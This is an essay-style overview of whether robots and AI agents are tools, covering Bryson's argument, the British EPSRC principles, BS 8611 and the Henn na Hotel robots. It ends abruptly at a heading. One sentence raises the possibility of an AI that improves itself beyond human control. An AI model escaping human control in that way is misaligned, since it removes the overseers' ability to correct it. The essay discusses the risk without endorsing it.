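# Are robots tools? The hammer analogy, autonomous machines, and what follows for design and accountability

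## What it means to call a robot a tool

A hammer is a simple tool. Nobody thinks a hammer wants anything or blames it for an injury, and its owner throws it away when it breaks. Many engineers, lawyers and philosophers hold that a robot, meaning a machine that senses and acts in the world, is a tool in the same sense, however complex it is. Others hold that the comparison fails once a machine chooses some of its own actions. The answer affects how people should design robots and who should be accountable for the harm they cause.

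The fullest statement of the tool view is a book chapter by a computer scientist, Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By a slave Bryson means a servant that somebody owns. Her sense of "robot" is wide: a digital assistant that listens and talks counts, because it turns perception into action. The tool argument has five premises:

1. People make robots for human purposes.
2. A robot's worth lies in its usefulness, so people should spend money and time on it in proportion to that and not much more.
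3. Owners keep a robot while it serves them and discard or replace it when it doesn't.
4. A robot is never responsible for harm. The fault lies with whoever operated it or, if it was badly made, with the manufacturer.
5. A robot has no claims of its own. Its owner owes it nothing beyond the ordinary decency that applies to any artefact.

The conclusion is that people should design robots, and account for what robots do, as they would with any other tool.

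Bryson cares most about responsibility. She argues that people set a robot's goals, either directly or by specifying how it will acquire its intelligence, so those goals always trace back to somebody's deliberate decision. Nobody expects moral agency from a cash machine or a dishwasher, and she sees no technological reason to expect it from a mobile gun that aims itself. Being more dangerous doesn't make a machine more of a moral agent. She worries that organisations will use their machines to avoid responsibility. In one of her examples, a train misses its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and no one is there to apologise or to find the stranded passenger a taxi to the airport.

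Engineers often hold a shorter version of this view. In *Robot ethics and bad workmen*, an editorial for a robotics journal, Loughlin relied on the proverb about the bad workman who blames his tools. More recently, *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) holds that humans have agency, goals and desires, while any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)".

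### Four claims in one word

"Robots are tools" can be a claim about what robots are, about how people see them, about how engineers should build them, or about how the law should treat them. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest.

*Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017), a reply to a set of British principles for robotics, discusses the gap between what robots are and how people see them. If robots are only tools, people may still see more in them, even when nobody has disguised the machinery. In a 1944 experiment that Prescott cites, viewers of a crude animation of moving geometric shapes described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people. Owners of the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, talk to it and come to feel camaraderie and gratitude, according to ISPR's *Extending legal protection to social robots* (2012). The legal scholar Ryan Calo notes that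 soldiers sometimes put themselves in danger to save a military robot. All of these people could have responded this way while knowing that they were dealing with shapes or machines.

Prescott also considers the reverse error, in which people keep seeing a robot as a tool even though it has a capacity that matters morally, such as the capacity to suffer. He doesn't say that any robot has such a capacity, but he asks how anyone would know if one did. He also objects to moving from "robots are tools" to "robots are *just* tools". The first claim is easy to accept, but the second rules out a robot also being something else, such as a companion. The two categories can overlap, as they do in a guide dog, which is both a working aid and a companion.

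Bryson says engineers should mass-produce a robot's body and continuously back up its memory somewhere else, so that no one ever hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. They should also build robots that do not suffer. These instructions would be pointless if robots were unavoidably tools, as hammers are. Bryson's premise that robots have no claims is therefore largely a rule for designers. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, argues that people will own whatever they manufacture and that nobody should own a moral subject (more often called a "moral patient", a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake), so nobody should manufacture one. A builder could break that rule and produce a moral patient that somebody owned, even if it was called a tool.

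*A Brief History of AI Robotics*, a set of course slides from CSU Stanislaus, also treats the label as a choice. According to the slides, designers have started by assuming that a robot is a tool, an agent or part of a joint cognitive system, and this assumption affects whether they use artificial intelligence at all. The slides' example of a tool is a welding robot.

The law has the most freedom in how it classifies a robot. It lets companies own property and sue, though nobody thinks a company has feelings, and it could likewise keep treating a robot as a thing whatever went on inside it.

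### Definitions of a tool

Philosophers have written little on what a tool is. The oldest candidate definition, in Aristotle's *Politics*, is very wide and covers both lifeless and living instruments. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the lookout is a living one, because Aristotle counts an assistant in the crafts as a kind of instrument. He likewise calls a slave a living possession. He then imagines instruments that do their own work, obeying or anticipating what others want. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, he writes, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.

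By Aristotle's definition, a shuttle that weaves by itself is still a tool, so a robot can be autonomous and still be a tool. But the definition also covers some human beings, including look-out men and slaves. A look-out man who falls asleep is at fault, and owners wronged their slaves. Something can therefore be a tool in Aristotle's sense and still carry blame or have claims, so the last two premises of the tool argument do not follow from calling a robot a tool.

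Bryson's argument depends on a narrower sense of "tool". Human servants have goals and desires of their own, which they deserve to pursue, whereas a robot whose only goals come from its user is more like an extension of that user. Aristotle wrote something uncomfortably similar about the slave, whom he described as a living but separated part of the master's body. He was wrong, because slaves had many goals that were not their masters'. Whether Bryson is right about a particular robot depends on whether all its goals come from its user.

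The more recent *Is AI a tool or are you?*, by the pseudonymous blogger hilariusbookbinder, suggests that something is a tool only if it increases its user's agency. A rake meets this condition because it makes clearing leaves faster and easier on the back, and the clearing is still recognisably the raker's own act. A Rube Goldberg machine that takes a dozen steps to staple some paper does not, because it makes the job harder. A tool can also stop being one when its user comes to depend on it, as when morphine that freed a patient from pain after surgery takes away an addict's freedom. The blogger thinks students who hand their assignments to a chatbot are becoming dependent in a similar way.

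This is a good test of whether a machine is good for someone, but it seems less good as a definition of a tool. "Agency" here covers both getting results and doing the work oneself, and a machine that works alone can increase the first without the second. A dishwasher gets more plates clean than its owner could in the same evening, but the owner isn't washing them. If only results count, nearly any capable machine is a tool, but if the user must also do the work, even a dishwasher may not be one.

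Others define a tool by its predictability or by human control over it. Engen (2026), in *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* ("Stop calling AI a tool"), holds that a tool has a user, has something it works on, and behaves predictably. Engen counts a midwife's ultrasound scanner as a tool, but not artificial intelligence. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes a "tool conception" in which officials use AI systems for set purposes and so remain the moral agents. It adds that opaque models, partly autonomous systems and long supply chains make this arrangement harder to maintain.

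The law professor Frank Fagan drops the demand for oversight and, in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), defines an autonomous tool as a device that does something useful, originates with humans and runs without supervision. A wild honeybee is useful and unsupervised, but it isn't an autonomous tool because it doesn't originate with humans. In Fagan's view, a farmed honeybee is a tool but not an autonomous one, because the beekeeper has to look after it. The farmed bee is also a problem for Engen, because no beekeeper can predict which flower it will visit next.

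Software engineers use "tool" for something an AI agent uses, which puts the agent in the place of the person holding the hammer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, applies the word to the programs through which an agent acts, such as one that fetches a web page. In that paper, the user who sets the agent to work may be another AI agent.

### Three kinds of autonomy

People on both sides of the argument use "autonomous" to mean different things. In the weakest sense, an autonomous machine acts without moment-to-moment direction. A thermostat does this, and so does a vending machine, which, as Fagan points out, sells drinks all day with no vendor present.

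In another sense, autonomy depends on where the behaviour comes from. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which holds that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning. By that measure, the vending machine has no autonomy. Learning also reduces the maker's control. *Robots' Legal Personality* (2017), from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, notes that manufacturers of smart robots often cannot fully foresee what their machines will do.

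A software agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps) can also choose the subgoals for reaching an end that its user has set. In Fagan's example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a birthday party gets a list of things to think about. Someone who simply tells an agent to plan the party may find that it has picked a theme, drawn up the guest list and shopped for presents.

Autonomy and learning vary independently. A machine can run unattended for years without learning anything, and a program that has learned everything it does may still need a person to approve each step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as a matter of degree and grades it separately from an agent's efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

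The historian Yuval Noah Harari contrasts tools with agents in Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). He argues that a knife cannot decide whether to wound someone or cut a salad, whereas an armed drone with AI can select its own targets. He also cites AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world champion at Go in 2016 with a new style of play. In both cases the machine chose the means, but people set the goal when they told AlphaGo to win and sent the drone to attack. Bryson can accept Harari's account of both and still maintain that the goals came from people. She cannot, however, infer from this that people chose, or would have approved, each thing the machine did along the way.

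None of the three amounts to agency as philosophers use the word. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers against confusing their sense of "agent" with the philosophical one. In engineering, an agent is a program that pursues tasks, while in philosophy, agency has to do with intentions and with actions that mental states cause.

### Richards and Smart's fancy hammer

The hammer comparison gained much of its popularity in law from a paper by Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, which they presented in 2012 at We Robot, a conference in Miami. Smart told the audience that robots would always be tools, and that he was wary of thinking of them as anything other than "a really, really fancy hammer", as Wendy Grossman reported in the Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*. The paper makes a more cautious claim, in a passage that appears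 in Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, that robots are tools and will remain so "for many years".

Richards and Smart define a robot as a constructed system that displays physical and mental agency but is not alive, according to a review in Jotwell. They argue that this agency is only apparent, because a robot is deterministic and the same inputs always produce the same outputs. But it never receives the same inputs twice, since its sensors detect differences too small for a person to notice, such as half a degree in temperature or a slight shift in the light. The robot may therefore turn left on Monday and right on Tuesday in what looks like the same room, and an onlooker may attribute the difference to free will. Richards and Smart call this projection of human qualities onto robots the "android fallacy". They fear that lawmakers who commit it will regulate robots by their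 form rather than their function, and that designers will escape responsibility for what they built.

A robot's action can be written as *a* = *f*(*x*, *s*), where *x* is everything its sensors register and *s* is its internal state, from stored data to worn bearings. Determinism means that the same *x* and *s* always give the same *a*. Prediction requires much more, because someone has to know *f*, *x* and *s* precisely enough and work out *a* before the robot moves.

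So determinism does block the inference that Richards and Smart attack, from capricious behaviour to a will, but it is a much weaker reason for calling something a tool. A roulette machine that draws its numbers from radioactive decay is not deterministic, yet nobody thinks it has stopped being a device. Human brains may turn out to be deterministic, but most philosophers would not conclude that people are tools or that nobody is ever to blame. Many language models also pick their words partly at random, so the literal claim that the same inputs produce the same outputs is false of them in ordinary use, though this seems to matter very little to whether they are tools.

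Foreseeability matters more than determinism, because much of the law of negligence asks what a reasonable person could have foreseen. In Stanford CIS's *The Path of Robotics Law*, the legal scholar Jack Balkin describes the behaviour of robots and AI systems as "emergent", meaning that people may be unable to predict it, and treats this as a central difficulty in dividing responsibility among human beings. Unpredictability need not excuse anyone. A person who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground can foresee a bite without knowing which child it will bite, and a company that releases a machine it cannot predict at least knows that the machine is unpredictable. Determinism can help investigators afterwards. With a full record of the inputs and the internal state, they could in principle rerun the machine and see it do the same thing. That would show what happened, though with a large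 learned system it might not show why.

At the conference, the law professor Ian Kerr objected to the hammer analogy. According to the notes in Blackman (2012), *we robot conference how should the law think about robots*, he argued that the android fallacy presents "tool" as a literal description when it is another metaphor, and that people already have social relationships with their tools. The objection is fair, because the paper he was criticizing had warned lawyers to choose their metaphors carefully, but it doesn't show that the metaphor is a bad one.

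### Five machines, from hammer to software agent

The premises are easier to judge against particular machines.

| Machine | Acts without moment-to-moment direction | Learned behaviour | Choice of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | None |
| Dishwasher | Yes | No | None |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Little, in simple models | Its path across the floor |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Much of it, especially recognising objects | Speed, lane and route |
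| Software agent | Yes | Nearly all of it | Subtasks, and which other programs to use |

People made all five for human purposes. But the software agent's maker gives it a general ability, and the user supplies the purpose later, often in a single sentence that leaves out a great deal.

Usefulness is the obvious standard for the first four. Robot vacuum cleaners jam on pieces of Lego, and Science Focus mentions at least one that ran over a puppy's mess and spread it widely. An owner can weigh such failures against clean floors as dispassionately as with any appliance, though one who has grown fond of the robot may put up with more. A software agent is harder to judge, because a user who sees only the finished result may not know what the agent did to get it.

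What it means to discard a machine also depends on the machine. Throwing out a broken hammer gets rid of it completely. Scrapping a self-driving car leaves the same software driving every other car in the fleet. A software agent can be cancelled, but there is no object to throw away.

Whether a machine has moral claims of its own is separate from everything in the table, and does not depend on its autonomy. Bryson holds that connecting perception to action does not by itself make something a moral subject. This seems right, because a machine might choose all its subtasks and feel nothing. By the same reasoning, a very simple machine that could suffer would have moral claims.

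The five machines differ in how easily responsibility for harm can be assigned. If a hammer hits a thumb, the person swinging it was careless, but if the head flies off, the maker may be at fault. When a dishwasher floods a kitchen, responsibility similarly falls on the owner who loaded it badly or the factory that fitted a bad hose. The person inside a self-driving car may have done nothing except name a destination, which leaves the owner, the carmaker and the software company to argue over who is responsible for a crash. With a software agent, the user asked for a result and the agent chose a harmful step towards it, using a model, a product built on that model and outside services that may all have come from different firms. In all five cases it makes sense to say that the machine is not to blame. Bryson's premise also implies that some operator or manufacturer is, which is much easier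 to establish for the hammer than for the agent. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no person seems fairly to blame.

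## The British Principles of Robotics: a rule that robots are tools

In September 2010 two British funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), held a retreat on robots and society. They invited people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The participants wrote five principles, which the EPSRC put on its website in 2011. The principles turned the view that robots are tools into advice for the people who design, sell and use robots.

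The councils had not asked for a document, but Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics wanted something to show for their time. The councils worried that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and the organisers told participants that this would badly hurt the economy. They also hoped to draw media attention away from people who were promoting fear of robots. The participants added that robots are not responsible parties under the law and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. Everyone knew this would annoy some prominent roboticists.

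The group started from Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, reject these laws partly because they don't work. No robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm. The laws also address the wrong party, since real law has to bind the people who design and use robots. The five replacements, in plain words, are these:

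1. Robots are multi-use tools. Nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Their makers should follow design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make a robot's machine nature transparent.
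5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

### The weapons exception

Boden and colleagues explain the first principle by comparing robots with knives, which can spread butter or stab people, and with the guns that farmers use on vermin. Most societies control knives and guns without banning them. An inventive user could use almost any robot violently, so the principle concerns what the designer intended the robot to do.

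Calling robots tools gives no reason to forbid armed ones, because a rifle is a tool too, so the ban needed a separate argument. According to Bryson, the group held that a robot cannot be responsible for a killing, and concluded that people should not be able to use robots as tools for killing. This conclusion suited most of those present, who had pacifist leanings. But armies were already using armed robots, and the group came to accept that a document opening with a rule everyone knew to be false would have little influence, so it made an exception for national security.

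That leaves a ban on armed robots in civil life. In a note she added to the article in 2023, Bryson says the ban rules out lethal police robots, because police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. But many legal systems also let police kill to protect someone else, such as a hostage, and a robot could do that. The principle doesn't mention the police, so a government that classed a counter-terrorist raid as national security could claim the exception.

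### Duties for designers

The explanation of the second principle presents the off switch mainly as a way to protect privacy. A care robot might usefully watch a frail person day and night and send what it records to a hospital, but that person also has a right to privacy and to refuse treatment. Boden and colleagues want designers to limit how long anyone keeps the data, and suggest an off switch as one way to respect such rights. Bryson adds that a household robot can pick up a family's conversations, papers and daily schedule. People may think of it as a pet and forget that it can pass all this on.

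Under the same principle, one or more people are always legally and morally responsible if a robot breaks the law. Who is responsible depends on the case. Designers sometimes have to think ahead, because a robot may learn and change its behaviour. Users may make it do things its designers never foresaw, and an owner may have to supervise a user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child.

Under the third principle, robots should be safety tested like toys and household appliances, and should be secure against hackers. Bryson wants robot manufacturers to have exactly as much responsibility as the makers of cars or power tools. The group first included a phrase giving makers and owners the right to build "self defence" into a robot, such as a device that gives thieves and vandals an electric shock. It then deleted the phrase and concluded that nobody should arm a robot to protect itself. This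 is stricter than existing law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without a reasonable excuse.

The fourth principle was the hardest to word. Some of the most promising robots, such as companions for people who cannot keep a pet, work partly by seeming alive, and the group did not want to ban them. But it worried that a company might tell an owner attached to a robot toy that the toy had needs, and then charge for meeting them. The group wanted to guarantee that anyone could "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the robot really is. It considered visible bar codes, or a database where parents could look up what a toy does. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, explains that people need this information for long-term decisions about money and affection, but that a robot need not display it constantly.

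For the fifth principle, the group took its model from cars. Britain's vehicle licensing agency, the DVLA, records a registered keeper for every car, whereas nobody had to register as the official owner of a dog or cat. Boden and colleagues preferred the car model, because people will want both to stop a harmful robot and to claim compensation. They suggest two versions:

- A licence and register, perhaps only for robots whose ownership isn't obvious, such as those that roam outside a house or work in a school or hospital.
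- A searchable online licence for every robot, with the names of its maker and of the person who acquired it. It could also describe what the robot does.

A register gives an injured person somewhere to start, but it doesn't settle who was at fault, just as the registered keeper of a car may not have been driving it. The group accepted that a designer and a user might share the blame when a malfunction comes partly from bad design and partly from the user's modifications.

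### From principles to British Standard BS 8611

The principles were only advice on a web page, and Bryson (2016) admits being unsure whether that made them policy. They reached industry through a technical standard. According to a case study for the REF, the national assessment of British university research, the principles prompted a working group on robot ethics, which led to British Standard BS 8611. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the standard in April 2016. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, the roboticist Alan Winfield, who worked on both the principles and the standard, calls BS 8611 almost certainly the world's first explicit ethical standard in robotics.

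BS 8611 adapts a method that safety engineers already use. The designer lists the ways a robot could do harm, estimates each risk, and chooses a measure to reduce it and a way to check that the measure works. The standard applies this method to psychological and social harms as well. The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards and risks, including deception, addiction and loss of employment.

Some of the standard's advice would not apply to a hammer. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), MachineBuilding.net's summary of the standard, describes the hazard of a robot trusting a person it shouldn't and suggests designing the robot to reach a safe state as a precaution. Robots that learn may also come to behave differently and pose different risks, even if they were identical when they left the factory, so designers and operators need a way to identify these changes in each robot.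 The standard's general benchmark is that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator doing the same thing.

*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) applies the method to an imaginary smart teddy bear. In a Robohub article, Winfield reports that the exercise led them to reject some functions as too risky and to suggest new ones, such as an announcement that "RoboTed needs to sleep now". This announcement is a small deception, and it involves the kind of invented need that worried the group in 2010. The difference is presumably that this one gets a child to put the toy down, while the group feared invented needs that would make a family pay. The fourth principle can allow the announcement because it forbids exploitation but leaves room for harmless pretence.

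The standard is weak because it offers only guidance, and no company can claim to comply with it. Winfield points out that voluntary standards can still gain force, for example when a licensing authority requires them or a government makes them a condition of its contracts. The 2016 edition also left out autonomous systems without a body, although Bryson counts digital assistants as robots.

BSI replaced its guide *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) with a new version on 27 March 2023. New types of robot had brought new hazards, according to BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*. BSI (2023) lists the clause that drew on the EPSRC principles in 2016 among the parts it updated to help users identify ethical risks.

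### Bryson's case for the rule

The principles come with explanations but not much argument. Bryson supplied one in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, which appeared in the year of the retreat. It has four steps:

1. People own robots and determine their goals.
2. Treating robots as persons misdirects time, money and affection.
3. It also lets organisations shed blame.
4. So nobody should build a machine to which people owe anything.

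Bryson argues that because people determine a robot's goals, they also determine whether anything can go badly for it. A robot cannot be frustrated unless someone gives it goals it cannot meet. Even then, frustration won't distress it unless someone has programmed it to react that way instead of treating frustration as a planning problem.

This is most convincing for a machine whose motives somebody wrote by hand. For machines that learn, Bryson argues in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that designers remain responsible because they understand the basic principles of optimisation behind machine learning, even when they can't interpret each part of the result. That understanding seems enough to make them responsible, just as a person who trains a guard dog is responsible for it without knowing what goes on in its brain. But it doesn't show that designers chose all the machine's goals, since a well-understood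 training method can still produce a machine that surprises the people who trained it.

Bryson worries about misdirected care because people have limited time for relationships. She thinks they already spend too much of it on substitutes for company, from radio to computer games, and that robots could make this worse. She mentions fatal accidents caused by drivers tending to their Tamagotchi, a digital pet that needs constant care. But she concedes that isolated old people are healthier with a dog, and that becoming overly attached to a robot might sometimes do good. Whether robots replace human company or provide company to people who lack it is an empirical question, and the chapter has little evidence about robots themselves.

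Bryson compares blaming a robot with blaming the American privates who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. She writes that some of the privates may have been culpable, but that ultimate responsibility lay within the chain of command that created their environment. An organisation's responsibility is even clearer when the subordinate is a machine it built or bought. At the time, the United States was funding research on battlefield robots capable of "moral decision making". Bryson thinks people should talk only of machines operating correctly within limits that people have set.

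The last step in the argument, that building a robot with moral claims would be wrong, depends on ownership, because makers own what they make and nobody should own a person. The preceding points don't establish this step, since care for a robot is misdirected only if the robot has no such claims. If it could suffer, looking after it would be a good use of somebody's time.

*Patiency Is Not a Virtue* adds a more general argument. ("Patiency" means being a moral patient.) Bryson holds that nobody can discover the right moral status for robots, because people design both the robots and the ethical system they enter. She thinks people should aim for a coherent system that disturbs existing norms as little as possible. In her account, giving robots moral status would flatter people and possibly make very complex machines easier to control, but it would also make people's own responsibility less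 clear. The robots would gain the ability to fear injury and humiliation. A robot that is never built loses nothing, unless unbuilt robots have rights. Designers can therefore leave suffering out without deciding whether machines have experiences.

### The word "slaves"

Bryson's interest in the subject began at MIT in the 1990s, where she worked on a robot with a head, a torso and no arms. She recalled on Eric Molinsky's podcast *Imaginary Worlds* that visitors told her it would be unethical to unplug it. She replied that it wasn't plugged in, and then that it didn't work. A paper about the experience attracted little notice, so when she had another chance to publish, she chose a title that would be hard to ignore.

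"I regret this now," Bryson told Molinsky. Readers thought she was saying that robots could be human and that people should treat them badly anyway, although the chapter had made clear that she meant servants. Bryson later wrote that she had assumed humanity had rejected human slavery, and had expected the word "slave" to emphasise that robots are not human. She realised that nobody can use the word without invoking its history, and dropped the line from her talks.

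Some objections remain after the change of word. Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, argued on the same programme that people who treat a thing like a slave will suffer side effects, even if the thing isn't conscious. Bryson thinks the best argument against her position is a similar worry, that mistreating humanlike machines may lead people to mistreat humans and animals. Her reply relies on the fourth principle, that designers shouldn't make robots that fool people into feeling the empathy they owe to a moral patient. This principle helps only if people respond to robots according to what they know about them.

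### Prescott's four quadrants

The psychologist Tony Prescott doubts that they do. In April 2016 he chaired a workshop in Sheffield where researchers reconsidered the principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics* that the participants voted on fourteen possible changes or additions and agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending through "a thorough and inclusive process". In 2017 the journal *Connection Science* printed the principles for the first time, with their wording almost unchanged, alongside the workshop's commentaries.

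In his commentary, Prescott traces how the description of robots changes from "multi-use tools" in the first principle to "just tools" in the explanation of the second and "simply tools of various kinds" in the introduction. He thinks the group turned a fact about most existing robots into a claim about what robots must be. That is a bad inference, because no one could tell from the robots of 2010 what later engineers would be unable to build. Prescott makes the same complaint about the group's contrast between real intelligence and the impression of it. Scientists still disagree about what intelligence and emotion are in humans, so he sees no basis for ruling in advance that machines cannot have them.

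His distinction between what robots are and how people see them gives four combinations, each with its own ethical problems.

| | People see robots as just tools | People see robots as having psychological capacities |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots are just tools** | I. Make designers and users responsible, and prevent deceptive design. | II. Take account of relationships that people value, and of their belief that a robot can suffer when it can't. |
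| **Robots have significant psychological capacities** | III. Find out whether people are mistreating beings that can suffer, or creating them without noticing. | IV. Work out how people can live alongside a new kind of being. |

Prescott puts the British principles in the first quadrant and argues that the other three are all possible, at least in theory.

The second quadrant includes people who, like the Roomba owners, grow fond of a machine that nobody has disguised. Their fondness doesn't mean anyone has deceived them, since cinema audiences also weep over characters they know to be fictional. For the same reason, Prescott does not find it strange to mourn a lost robot dog, or to propose, as a South Korean charter did, that wilfully damaging a robot should be unlawful. Bryson agrees about the psychology. She too compares robots with fictional characters, and wants people to be able to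 enjoy the attachment while knowing the robot has no moral claims. She and Prescott disagree about how much weight such attachments should have.

The third quadrant poses a more serious problem for the tool view. Prescott cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who warns that people could unknowingly build robots that suffer. One prominent theory ties consciousness to the integration of information, which might not need a biological brain. Neurologists are asking whether small, isolated areas of activity in badly damaged brains could be minimally conscious, and biologists are debating whether fish feel pain. This research suggests that consciousness might not require anything as large or complex as an intact human brain. It doesn't show that any robot is conscious, but it makes Prescott's question of how anyone would know more important, and engineers who are certain that robots are just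 tools have little reason to ask it.

Prescott also fears that this certainty could keep people from noticing the early signs of an AI that improves itself beyond human control. That concern doesn't really depend on his table, because a machine could escape control without feeling anything, even if everyone involved still correctly called it a tool.

Prescott is a director of a company that develops companion robots, and a strict reading of the fourth principle could hurt its business. His point about the faulty generalisation is still valid.

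### Boddington on a robot's task

The ethicist Paula Boddington (2017) argues in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that a product's purpose may be hard to establish inside a complicated institution. This is a problem even if every robot is a tool, because consumer law requires a product to be fit for its purpose, and somebody has to know what that purpose is.

Her example is a robot that helps hospital patients to drink. Dehydration is a common and serious problem on wards, especially among the elderly, and some patients can't easily reach or hold a cup. Even if the robot works perfectly, never spilling, scalding anyone or giving too much, better-hydrated patients may wet the bed more often, and staff may respond by fitting catheters. Some patients will become incontinent, a condition they rarely recover from, and will need specialist accommodation before they can leave. Others will fall on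 the way to the toilet, and all these effects could get worse as the robot gets better at its job.

A cup with a long straw might do much the same, so the example is consistent with calling the robot a tool. But it is a reason not to judge a tool by how well it performs one narrow function, because replacing a care assistant with a machine also removes things nobody had listed as part of the job, such as the reassurance a patient gets from a few words over a glass of water. Managers may not notice the loss, because the staff who do this work are usually on the lowest grades.

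Responsibility can also shift without anyone noticing. When a care assistant neglects a patient, people see a lack of diligence. Boddington suggests that once a robot takes over, they may attribute the same neglect to difficulty operating the machine. This can happen without any organisation blaming the robot. She also thinks it may be unrealistic to identify one responsible person, as the fifth principle seems to require, when designers, managers and ward staff each understand only part of the system. The principle's drafters had allowed for shared liability. Even so, a register naming the robot's maker and buyer would be of limited help in Boddington's ward example, where the harm comes from how a safe machine fits into everyone else's work.

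### Keeping the rule if the description fails

Bryson presented *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* at the same Sheffield workshop and published a revised version in 2017. It therefore doesn't answer Prescott point by point, but it does address people who think robots should be more than ordinary machines. Bryson argues that AI is by definition an artefact, and that being made by people is a basic part of an artefact's nature as a machine. If AI did change what it means to be a machine, designers could still obey the fourth principle by telling users about the change.

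We can't tell whether a robot can suffer just from knowing that people made it. Bryson accepts this later in the article, where she says it might be feasible to build suffering into a robot, and that doing so would be as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car. She explains that the principles recommend good practice and don't try to determine what is possible.

Prescott is right about the wording, since the first four principles each open with a statement of fact. But most of the duties don't depend on those statements. If a robot turned out to feel pain, it would no longer be true that its owner owes it nothing. Its makers should still test it for safety and keep it from being a weapon, and an injured stranger should still be able to trace whoever is responsible for it, just as owners are responsible for their dogs' bites even though dogs feel pain. The duty of transparency would also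 remain, though an honest description of the robot would now have to include its pain.

The rule against building such a robot would also still hold, though somebody would have broken it. The rule is hard to follow, however, because engineers can test brakes before a car leaves the factory but have no agreed test for suffering. Bryson rejects moral demands that nobody can meet, which is one of her complaints about Asimov's laws. Builders who cannot tell whether a robot would suffer can at best avoid building robots they suspect would. She writes that many AI systems already exist and that none of them suffers. That is easy to believe of a chess program, but for more complex machines it assumes an answer to Prescott's question.

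Bryson considers the possibility that useful intelligence might require something like pain. In that case, she says, society should stop, take advice and work out laws and norms before continuing. This is sensible if people learn of the problem before anyone builds such a robot. If they learn of it afterwards, then under the rule the builder did wrong, but there is little guidance on what to do with the robot. A manufacturer can recall a car with faulty brakes and scrap it, but scrapping a robot that can suffer might be a second wrong. On Bryson's principles nobody should own such a robot either, which leaves open who would look after it and whether the law should treat it as a person.

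## Discarded machines: hotel robots, a child's companion and GPT-4o

According to the tool argument, people keep a robot while it is useful and get rid of it when it isn't. Hideo Sawada, the owner of the Henn na Hotel in Nagasaki, Japan, did that. He opened the hotel in 2015 and wanted robots to make up 90 percent of the staff of "the most efficient hotel in the world", according to Gizmodo's *Robots Ruin Robot Hotel*. He started with about 80 robots and increased the number to 243, but had removed more than half of them by January 2019, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the hotel.

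### Robots that made work for the staff

According to Hotel Management Network, the machines the hotel removed included its main concierge robot, two robot velociraptors at the check-in desk, two robots that carried luggage, and Churi, the doll-shaped assistant in each room.

The reception robots couldn't answer questions about local attractions or the way to the airport, and an employee had to stand by whenever a guest's passport needed registering, according to Best Practice AI. The luggage carriers broke down when they got wet, and in some of the chain's hotels they couldn't reach every room. Churi could adjust the lights but couldn't tell guests when the theme park opened. One guest kept waking up to hear it ask him to repeat his request, until he realised it was responding to his snoring, according to The Real Deal's *These weren't the droids they were looking for* (2019).

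The Week's *Japanese robot hotel pulls plug on droid staff* reports that the robots often "created work rather than reduced it". This can happen even if the robots do most of their job. Suppose they save the staff 6 hours of work a day, but employees have to step in 30 times for 8 minutes each, which takes 4 hours. Repairs take another 2.5 hours, so the robots create 6.5 hours of work to save 6.

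6 − (30 × 8) / 60 − 2.5 = −0.5

The hotel loses half an hour a day. If employees had to step in only 26 times, it would roughly break even, so a few interruptions can determine whether the robots are worth keeping. This calculation leaves out the effects on guests, who lost sleep because of Churi but may have enjoyed checking in with a robot dinosaur.

Sawada judged the robots as any owner would judge a disappointing appliance. "When you actually use robots you realize there are places where they aren't needed," he said. The chain brought back human staff to maintain its service standards. Newspapers wrote that the hotel had "fired" its robots or laid them off, and Sawada said of Churi that "she got a bad reputation", but he still removed Churi. Nobody seems to have argued that he had wronged any of the machines.

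Robots can now do far more than Churi could. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has built an index of how well today's robots perform the tasks in American jobs. They can do three-quarters of the physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent, according to a summary published with Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. On cost alone, a person is still the better choice for nearly all the physical work robots can do, so an employer who applies the tool argument strictly will turn most of these robots down or, like Sawada, send them back.

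### Moxie and the maker's servers

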